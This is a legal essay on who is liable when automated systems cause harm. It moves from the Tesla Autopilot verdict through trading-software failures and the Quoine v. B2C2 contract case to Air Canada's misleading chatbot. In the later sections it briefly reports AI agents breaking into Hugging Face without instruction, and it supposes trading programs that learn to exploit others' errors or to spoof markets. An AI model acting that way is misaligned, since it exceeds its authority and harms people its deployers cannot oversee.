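Causation was the plaintiffs' main difficulty. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. Drivers without Autopilot had run the same stop sign. The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. The strikeouts make this plausible, but it is impossible to prove for a particular night.

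Tesla argued that the car had done as designed and that McGee "was driving the car; the car wasn't driving itself". It did not claim that its software had malfunctioned unforeseeably. That claim would have been hard to reconcile with Tesla's evidence that its engineers had considered, while developing Autopilot, that drivers might fail to pay attention or use it on the wrong roads. Tesla cited this evidence to show that it had taken care, but the evidence also shows that Tesla foresaw the kind of misuse that killed Benavides.

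The jury also heard about Tesla's public statements, including Elon Musk's prediction at a 2017 conference that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars within about two years. McGee didn't think Musk's remarks had affected his purchase, and Tesla complained that they were about future products. The remarks still made it harder for Tesla to argue that everyone understood Autopilot's limits.

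A dispute over evidence may also have hurt Tesla. According to Michigan Public (2025), the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert who recovered crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having. Tesla replied that Judge Bloom had already rejected the bad-faith accusation and that the lawyers had used the episode to inflame the jury. Whoever is right about Tesla's motive, the plaintiffs needed this data to show what the car had detected, and Tesla would not have had the same difficulty examining its own product.

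### How $129 million became $243 million

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. Florida generally applies several liability, so Tesla was liable for only its 33% share of the losses, about $43 million, plus the punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

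| | Jury's figure | Owed by Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides family, first award | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| Benavides family, second award | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.57 million |

Blaming the driver therefore relieved Tesla of 67% of the compensatory damages, or $86.43 million, and the plaintiffs could get nothing from McGee beyond their settlement with him. If McGee had been the one suing, he would have collected nothing in most states because of his share of the fault, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves, so the verdict is a less useful precedent for their families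 than its size suggests.

The punitive damages made the case expensive. Tesla could have avoided them by accepting the plaintiffs' $60 million settlement offer, which it refused (Fortune, 2025).

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in a ruling made public on February 20, 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

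### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). Several business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on July 9, 2026, before the parties had finished submitting their written arguments. The appeal concerns whether Tesla is liable at all, whether it should pay punitive damages, and how to calculate their maximum.

Tesla's supporters make a serious argument about incentives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that nobody would have called the Model S defective for lacking geofencing or a driver-facing camera if it had not had Autopilot. Tesla might have limited its liability by leaving the system out. If driver assistance saves lives overall, a liability rule that makes it costly to sell could kill more people than it protects, and jurors who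 see only one crash are badly placed to judge that tradeoff.

But there is a reason to treat the two cars differently: a driver who must steer has to look at the road most of the time, while a driver whose car steers for him can look away long enough to cause a crash. The system's maker creates that danger, and the plaintiffs asked for precautions against it, not for a foolproof car. The incentive also depends on what the precautions would have cost. A longer lockout would probably have been cheap, but automatic braking for objects outside the lane may not have been.

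Tesla has a stronger case on punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its courts have usually refused punitive damages against manufacturers that met industry standards. In 2025 a Florida appeals court refused them in Tesla v. Banner, another Autopilot case, because the system was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. A federal court applying Florida law normally follows such a decision unless it has good reason to think the Florida Supreme Court would disagree. The plaintiffs can point to differences, above all Tesla's record of McGee's 23 strikeouts, but they must explain why those differences amount to gross negligence.

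Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This point is weaker because punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant itself behaved, and a company with a third of the fault may have behaved very badly or only a little carelessly.

A Florida statute limits punitive damages here to three times the compensation "awarded", and the parties dispute whether that means the total compensation or only Tesla's share. Judge Bloom used the total of $129 million, which allows up to $387 million in punitive damages. Tesla used its share of $42.57 million, which allows up to $127.71 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the judge's reading with the example of a defendant 1% responsible for $1 million in losses, who would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face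 $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla also relies on a 2023 tobacco case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared punitive damages with the compensation left after subtracting the smoker's share, although Tesla concedes that the court did not expressly interpret the limit.

If Tesla won only this point, it would owe $170.28 million. If the court also accepted its constitutional argument that punitive damages should not exceed its share of the compensation, it would owe $85.14 million. It would owe $42.57 million without any punitive damages, and nothing if the court agreed that McGee was the only legal cause.

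Tesla's reading of the limit would also give it more to gain from blaming someone else. On the jury's figures, each percentage point of fault moved to the driver reduces the compensation Tesla owes by $1.29 million. If the limit on punitive damages fell in proportion, the most a jury could make Tesla pay in total would drop by $5.16 million per point.

### Deciding beforehand who answers

Britain has tried to avoid this contest for cars that really do drive themselves. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the injured person. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or find out why the software failed. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, and has the money and expertise to do so. The insurer can refuse to pay the person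 in charge of the car if the accident happened entirely because that person negligently let the car drive itself at the wrong time. It can also refuse or reduce a policyholder's claim if the policyholder tampered with the software or failed to install a safety-critical update.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with criminal law and regulation. For every car that the government authorizes as self-driving, a company, normally the manufacturer or software developer, must answer to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The immunity ends if he does not respond to the car's request to take over within the time allowed. The Act also makes it an offense to market an unauthorized car misleadingly as self-driving. In 2025 the government said it expected to bring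 the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

Neither Act would have decided Benavides, because both apply only to cars that can drive without a person monitoring them, and McGee's could not. The family would still have had to argue about the responsibility of the driver and the manufacturer, much as it did in Miami. Even with an authorized car, the parties may dispute who was in control at the critical moment. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before McGee's car hit the Tahoe, without recording a cause. A rule based only on the moment of impact would have treated him as driving unaided, which is why the period allowed for taking over matters.

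Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs in Benavides, told a Bloomberg podcast that the driver had been Tesla's "scapegoat" and that the company would have none once its cars drove themselves. A company with driverless cars can still blame someone outside the car, however. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise could fairly blame the other driver for the first impact, but only its own system for the dragging. It settled with her, and in 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

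In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a taxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. A 2017 Texas law already treated the owner of an automated driving system as the operator under traffic law. California chose a milder remedy. Since July 2026 its police have been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance, which goes to the state's motor vehicle regulator and carries no fine of its own.

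## Knight Capital's 2012 trading malfunction

Since July 2011, American stockbrokers have had to maintain controls that stop faulty orders, and a broker without them breaks the law even if nothing has gone wrong. Knight Capital had been violating this rule for more than a year when, on August 1, 2012, its order-routing program began buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. The firm lost more than $460 million.

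### How old code came back into use

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router, SMARS, received "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues until each parent order was filled. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in the 2013 order that settled its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

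The router once used a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares bought or sold and stopped the child orders when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. This did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the function.

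In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. It wrote new code to replace its old Power Peg code and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had previously switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if Knight removed the old code from every server. Knight began installing the new code in stages on July 27, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

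On August 1, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router did not receive that information. While the router was still trading, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers. That left the old code on those servers too, so more orders activated Power Peg.

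In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders and made 4 million trades totaling more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

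From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal Knight system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC criticized Knight for having no procedure to include these emails in its monitoring. If liability had depended on knowledge, as it did in *Bockhorst* and *Kane*, Knight could have argued that nobody knew of the fault until the trading began.

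### The duty to have controls

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains that the rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange and to those that let customers do so through them. A broker must have controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to limit the risks of that access, such as heavy losses and breaches of regulation. In particular, they must be designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders at an erroneous price or size, and duplicate orders. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

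The breach is therefore the missing control, and a malfunction does not excuse it. Knight could truthfully have said that nobody intended the trades and that nobody expected Power Peg to come back, but neither fact would have supplied the controls that it lacked. Blaming the technician would not have helped either, because the lack of any check on the work was one of the failures. According to the SEC, these were the main things missing:

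- The router had no control that compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered it, and Knight had no procedure for halting it when it behaved abnormally.
- No firm-wide capital limit automatically stopped orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block a trade.
- The main tool for monitoring risk showed positions only after the trades, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from.
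- Knight had no written procedures for installing the router's code or for retesting old code that it had altered, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.
- Its reviews checked that existing controls worked but did not consider what would happen if the router failed. The written description of the controls was incomplete, and the chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

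Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find these gaps. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether other systems could send faulty orders.

The rule requires only "reasonably designed" controls, so a broker with good ones could still argue that no reasonable design would have caught a given failure. This is similar to the test for negligence, but the SEC does not have to prove that the breach injured anyone. The SEC also has an easier case where the rule names the control. Knight could hardly have argued that automatic capital limits were unnecessary. It would have had more room to dispute the need for a second technician, because the rule doesn't mention one and the SEC relied on the general duty to manage risk.

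The SEC found that Knight had violated the rule "willfully", which in this part of the law means only that the person with the duty knew what he was doing, not that he knew he was breaking a rule. That definition fits Knight's decision to run a router without adequate limits. It fits less well with the SEC's other charge, that Knight had failed to mark short sales (sales of shares the seller does not own) and to arrange to borrow the shares, because the router made those sales and no one at Knight had chosen to make them. A judge might have asked who knew what he was doing, but Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court considered the question.

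Knight paid a penalty of $12 million, about 2.6% of its trading loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the first under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The loss did far more damage than the penalty. Knight's shares fell by three-quarters in two days, and the firm later merged with Getco, a rival that had helped rescue it (Associated Press, *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*, 2013). A small penalty was reasonable for a firm that had mostly harmed itself, but the settlement paid nothing to the investors who had traded at worse prices.

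### Hidden errors, a typing mistake and a rogue modeler

AXA Rosenberg, a money manager, got into trouble mainly for what it did after finding a software error. Its computer model chose clients' investments largely without human involvement. In April 2007 the firm connected a new risk-measuring component to the one that built portfolios. Some of the figures passed between the two components were decimals and others were percentages, and a coding mistake left them on different scales. The model therefore gave too little weight to risks that many stocks share, such as exposure to one industry.

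An employee found the mistake in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. A senior official told the staff to keep quiet and wait for the next version. Clients were already complaining about poor results, and the firm blamed market volatility. It corrected the code between September and November 2009 but did not tell the SEC until March 31, 2010, after examiners had announced a visit. It told clients two weeks later. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and caused $216.8 million in losses. The firm and two affiliates agreed to repay the full amount and pay a $25 million penalty. The SEC (2011) also charged co-founder Barr Rosenberg, who had ordered the silence. He agreed to pay $2.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from the industry, according to InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for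 life* (2011).

Prompt disclosure would have removed the worst charges, but perhaps not all of them. The SEC treated inadequate quality control over the coding as a separate breach, and it charged the parent company with misleading investors under provisions that required only negligence. The firm could already have been charged for putting code into use without an independent check, even before anyone knew of the error.

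Citigroup could blame its error on a trader. On May 2, 2022, the trader, at its London-based subsidiary, meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, creating a $444 billion order. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning the system allowed traders to override. Other controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but a trading algorithm began selling the rest in slices. The trader noticed and canceled the order about 15 minutes later, after Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. One index of European shares fell just over 4% during the episode, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

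In May 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms behave in the markets, fined Citigroup £27.8 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the financial soundness of large firms, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). The PRA called the trader's slip the immediate cause but punished Citigroup for its controls. The London system had no absolute limit on the total value of an order, although the New York desk had had one since 2013. The PRA had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls since 2018, as had the firm's own auditors and risk staff. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, described the case as the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

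Those rules are worded more strictly than the American one. They require "effective" controls that prevent erroneous orders, so a firm has less room to argue that a control was sensibly designed but failed. The difference matters in a case like Citigroup's, where a control asked a person to review the order, but the 711 warnings were so easy to click through that they gave little protection.

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, also had a dishonest insider, if the SEC's allegations are right. According to the SEC (2025), employees had recognized vulnerabilities in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019, but the firm failed to address them reasonably. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower protection rules. It had already repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. That September the SEC sued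 Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma modeler, alleging that Wu had manipulated the models to obtain millions of dollars in pay (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). The SEC considered Two Sigma a victim of Wu, but that did not excuse the firm from its duty to clients.

| Firm | What went wrong | Loss or repayment | Penalty on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
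| Knight Capital | Old code revived on one server | More than $460 million lost by the firm | $12 million |
| AXA Rosenberg | Scaling error, then concealment | $216.8 million lost by clients and repaid | $25 million |
| Citigroup | Trader's typing error | $48 million lost by the firm | £61.6 million in two fines |
| Two Sigma | Known weaknesses left in models | $165 million repaid to funds and accounts | $90 million |

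Citigroup's fines were larger than its loss, while Knight's penalty was a small fraction of its loss. Citigroup is a much bigger firm, the British regulators penalized failings that went back years, and they had already told Citigroup to improve.

### Faults that nobody can list beforehand

Knight could have caught the fault without foreseeing that a missed server would revive code from 2003. Comparing orders going in with orders going out would have exposed the problem whatever its cause. A firm-wide capital limit would also have stopped the trading, though only after some losses. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC unit that investigated Knight, said similarly in the SEC's announcement that brokers must ask, for each component, what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. A firm can answer those questions without knowing why a component might fail, so the same limits would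 work on an AI agent that trades for reasons its developer cannot explain.

This works because a runaway trading program has effects that are easy to measure, and because every order has to pass through the broker on its way to the exchange. AXA Rosenberg's error would have passed such a test because each portfolio looked plausible. An employee found the mistake only by comparing the old risk model with a new one. Many failures of AI systems are of this kind. When a chatbot invents a refund policy, the sentence looks much like a correct one, and no limit on size or price would catch it. An AI agent with a web browser and a company's passwords can also act through many channels, so its deployer may have no single place to check everything it does. The deployer could still restrict its access, its spending and the actions it can take without approval, but Citigroup's pop-up shows that approval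 may do little to prevent errors.

With hindsight, a regulator can nearly always name a control that would have prevented an accident. If omitting any such control counts as a breach, the duty becomes strict liability in practice. That would be unfair to a firm that had taken sensible precautions, though the firm would gain nothing by blaming the software. Specifying some controls in advance, as the market access rule does for capital limits, reduces the problem, but regulators may not yet know which controls to specify for newer AI systems.

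As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have penalized a firm for a malfunctioning AI trading agent. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions for the year to September and emphasized individual accountability, charging individuals in two-thirds of its standalone cases. That emphasis helps little when no individual did anything wrong. Joseph Hall of the law firm Davis Polk raised this problem in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without human instruction. He asked what could replace scienter, the intent or recklessness that securities fraud usually requires, if no person is behind a financial crime. A duty to have controls is a partial replacement. It would let the SEC punish a broker whose AI agent manipulated prices, but for poor supervision rather than fraud, and perhaps with a much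 smaller penalty.

The market access rule also covers only some of the firms involved. A broker must have controls to stop faulty orders sent through it by a customer's AI agent, and the fact that the agent was the customer's is no excuse. The rule places no such duty on the agent's developer unless the developer is a broker with market access. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC for its views on AI agents that trade through retail brokerages, including the accountability of developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

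## Quoine v. B2C2: whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The SEC could penalize Knight Capital without proving that anyone there knew of the fault, but what the parties knew can determine whether a contract made by two trading programs stands. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what each side knew about a mistaken trade that programs made around midnight, while nobody was watching.

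### The trades of April 19, 2017

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market maker, constantly offering both to buy and to sell so that other people could trade. Its Quoter program used prices from other exchanges to place Quoine's orders, which made up about 98% of the market making on the exchange. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but did not update Quoter. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Staff received no error message because the setting for such messages was off.

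Over the next six days, trading used up most of the old orders. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their debts at the price of buying the ether back from the remaining orders, and by the night of April 19 it calculated that their collateral was too small. It automatically placed orders for them to buy ether at the best available price to repay the loans.

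That price came from B2C2, an English trading firm whose software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, a co-founder who had written nearly all of the software, knew that the exchange might sometimes have too few orders, so he had added a fallback, or "deep price", of 10 bitcoin for one ether. B2C2's software sold 309.2518 ether for about 3,092.5 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

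For 10 ether, B2C2 would have received 100 bitcoin instead of 0.4. According to the Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), B2C2's software valued bitcoin at $1,200 and ether at $50. At those values, B2C2 would have gained $119,500 by exchanging $500 of ether for $120,000 of bitcoin. It gained about $3.7 million on all the trades together. Pulsar could not have paid its part, since it owned about 13.5 bitcoin and Quoine's software had sold about 3,000 on its behalf.

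Quoine canceled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's conditions that a filled order was "irreversible". It won at trial, and in February 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on the contract by four votes to one. The trial judge declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin because the price had risen so much since 2017, and left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

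### Quoine's argument from mistake

Quoine pointed to a statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that Quoine had not told users that this was a new term of their contract. Four of them added that the statement would not have covered these trades anyway, since both programs had calculated their orders correctly.

Quoine's main argument was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can undo a contract when only one side was mistaken. Under the ordinary rule, the contract is void if one party was wrong about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other party actually knew. Singapore also has a more flexible rule in equity, the part of the law that judges developed to prevent unfair results. It lets a court set the contract aside even if the other party only ought to have known of the mistake, provided that party also behaved unconscionably.

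Quoine argued that Pulsar and Tomita had believed they were buying at about the market price, and that Boonen had programmed the deep price to profit from such errors. It said that if the two sides had met on a trading floor just before the trade, both would have seen that something had gone wrong.

B2C2 replied at trial that only knowledge at the moment of the contract counted. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades at that moment, so this amounted to claiming that the firm had no knowledge. The argument would protect any firm that left its trading entirely to software. The commentators Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, whom the court quoted, wrote that such immunity "cannot be correct".

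### What the programmer knew

Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, rejected the imagined meeting as artificial, because the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a last look at the terms. But he also rejected the view that using programs made knowledge irrelevant. Both programs were "deterministic", which he defined as always producing the same output from the same input. He added that such a program does only what its programmer has told it to do and cannot develop its own responses. A judge can therefore trace the order back to the person who wrote the instruction.

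Under the majority's test, a court asks whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake. He only has to foresee the type of mistake, not the details. The court also counts what he or the person running the program learns after the program is written, up to the moment of the contract. If Boonen had noticed the shortage of orders on April 18 and left his program running to exploit it, B2C2 could have lost.

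Some evidence counted against Boonen. He had first set the deep price close to infinity, then at about 50 bitcoin and finally, in June 2016, at 10, partly so that the exchange would not reject the orders. Quoine's expert thought lowering the price made trades at the deep price more likely. The software limited how much ether it would sell but not how much bitcoin it could receive. Boonen had also changed its settings on April 13, the day Quoine's fault began, and he admitted that he hoped to profit if anyone ever accepted the deep price.

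But he had an innocent explanation for each point. He said his software would have stopped without a fallback price, and that he set the price high enough that B2C2 would not regret a sale in a market he considered risky. He said the changes on April 13 were routine, and that he was trading on 15 exchanges and had not noticed the shortage of orders on this one. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, believed him and found that the deep price was opportunistic but not sinister. The Court of Appeal saw no reason to overturn that finding.

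The majority also held that there had been no mistake about a term of the contract. Pulsar and Tomita understood their orders, which were to buy at the best available price, but were wrong about how well Quoine's exchange would work. Menon compared Quoine's fault to a falsehood Quoine had told its customers. If a falsehood leads someone to accept an innocent stranger's offer, the stranger can still enforce the contract. Without a mistake about a term, the ordinary version of the argument would have failed whatever Boonen had known.

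### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the ordinary rule on mistake did not apply, but he thought equity should apply. His test was whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that the trade resulted from a fundamental error. Boonen himself had seen it, and at 6:15 the next morning he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the email little weight because he wrote it after the trades, and because a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown was unlikely to have reported one.

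Mance objected that the majority's test is almost impossible to satisfy. Boonen would have needed either "prophetic foresight" of these particular trades or a belief that no trade at the deep price could ever be genuine. Boonen avoided a finding that he held that belief by saying he had wanted to cover some unfathomable market event, although none had ever happened. The test therefore favors a programmer who has not thought much about who might accept his price. An honest failure to think about it might help him, but willful blindness would not, since the court treats it as knowledge.

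On these facts Mance's result seems fairer. Quoine acted within a day, and B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. His test is harder to apply to a price that is two or three times the market rate, where reasonable traders might disagree about whether there was an error. A firm might not know whether its trades were final, and trading programs quickly resell what they buy. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance answered that a court could refuse to undo a trade when doing so would harm someone else. The majority could reply that an exchange can write a clear cancellation rule in advance, as Quoine had tried and failed to do.

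### A program that learns

The majority limited its rule to deterministic programs. Thorley had said that the law would need to develop, particularly for a computer that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

Suppose B2C2's software had learned to set prices from the results of earlier trades, and Boonen had told it only to maximize profit. In training, it might have learned that some buyers will pay almost anything when few orders remain, and started asking for 10 bitcoin at those times. Boonen would not have chosen that price or thought about who might pay it. A judge who looked only at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program would find no relevant knowledge, and B2C2 would keep the money. It would be in a stronger position than a firm whose programmer had chosen the price and had to explain it in court.

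The rule on later knowledge would help in some cases, because once B2C2's staff had seen one such trade in their records, they could not easily claim ignorance of the next. For the first trade, a judge could treat the choice of goal and training data as the relevant programming, and ask whether Boonen should have expected a program rewarded only for profit to exploit other people's errors. But the words "only ever" would still be a problem, because most of such a program's offers would be ordinary. Mance's test would work as before, since it does not depend on how the program arrived at the price.

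"Deterministic" is also a poor description of the programs for which the majority's reasoning works, because that reasoning depends on whether a person chose the program's response. A developer can run a trained AI model with fixed settings and no random element, so that it always gives the same output for the same input. But nobody will have written its individual responses, and what a programmer was thinking will not explain them.

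Because Boonen both wrote B2C2's software and ran the firm, the court did not have to decide whether a developer's knowledge counts against a separate firm that uses the software. A firm that buys its trading software may know nothing of the design, and the developer may know nothing of the market in which the firm uses it. If the developer's knowledge does not count against the firm, buying software could protect a firm better than writing it.

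### United States v. Coscia

A program's design can also defeat the no-knowledge claim, even in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. If Coscia wanted to buy cheaply, for example, large offers to sell would make supply look plentiful. When the price fell to the small order's price, the program canceled the large ones.

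American law calls this spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can fill it. Honest traders cancel orders too, so prosecutors had to show what Coscia intended when his program placed its orders. Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017) reports Park's testimony that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy". Willkie's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* (2017) notes that the Seventh Circuit relied heavily on Park's evidence. The court upheld Coscia's convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud, for which he had received a 36-month sentence (Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017)).

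The jury could find that Coscia intended to cancel each order, even if he did not decide on each one individually, because he had made that decision when he commissioned the program. Boonen, by contrast, had a legitimate reason for including the deep price and accepted that B2C2 would be bound if anyone took it.

If a program discovered spoofing on its own, prosecutors would have no witness like Park, and they would need to show that somebody noticed what it was doing and let it continue. American computer-intrusion law raises the same problem, and so does the English law of deceit as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reads it.

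### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. That December the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider it favorably. It has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

The text, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with an official guide, covers both deterministic systems and those whose output varies. Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's output. If they have no such agreement, the output counts as the act of "the person who uses the system for that purpose". To identify that person, a judge may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known what the system was doing, and cannot disown the act merely because it was unexpected. A deployer whose AI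 agent orders too much stock would be the buyer, although it could still have a claim against the developer.

This rules out the argument in contract disputes that the system is a separate actor, and the guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own. Under Article 10, unless another law provides otherwise, a party does not escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule "on the sole ground that it used an automated system". The party keeps any defense that a person acting without software would have.

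Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives some protection against unexpected acts. The other party cannot rely on the system's act if two conditions hold:

- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the act; and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

If a shop's AI agent offered a new laptop for one dollar, the shop could probably refuse to sell, but a customer who accepted a plausible mistaken discount could probably hold the shop to it. The shop's own surprise is not enough, so this protection is narrower than the claim that a malfunction was unforeseeable.

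Article 8 might not have changed the result in *Quoine*. Pulsar could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. But whether B2C2 should have known this depends on whether a judge imagines a trader looking at the prices, as Mance did, or accepts that nobody was looking. The parties' agreement also overrides the article, and B2C2 would have relied on the term that made filled orders irreversible. UNCITRAL considered a rule on state of mind, under which a judge could look at how someone had designed the system and put it into operation. It dropped the rule, partly because contract laws differ so much in what they require, and left the question to judges.

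The drafters encouraged businesses to settle these matters in their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have been preparing standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute had not approved their working draft of May 28, 2026. Such terms can determine which of two trading firms bears the cost of a strange order.

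## A chatbot's false promise: Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

Trading firms can agree in advance who bears the cost of a strange order, but a customer using a company's chatbot has rarely negotiated anything. If the chatbot's answer is false, a court may have to decide whether the statement counts as the company's own and whether the company was careless. Companies have lost where only the first question mattered, and have mostly won where the claimant also had to prove carelessness. The exception is Moffatt v. Air Canada, where the airline lost on both questions after offering almost no evidence of the care it had taken.

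### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where the posted policy excluded requests made after the trip.

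According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an airline employee told Moffatt by telephone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38 in Canadian dollars, and applied for a partial refund on November 17. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the page the chatbot had linked, but the airline still refused the refund.

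Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada argued it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives" but had not explained why. The phrase "separate legal entity" is his paraphrase of that argument, although *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) quotes it as the airline's own.

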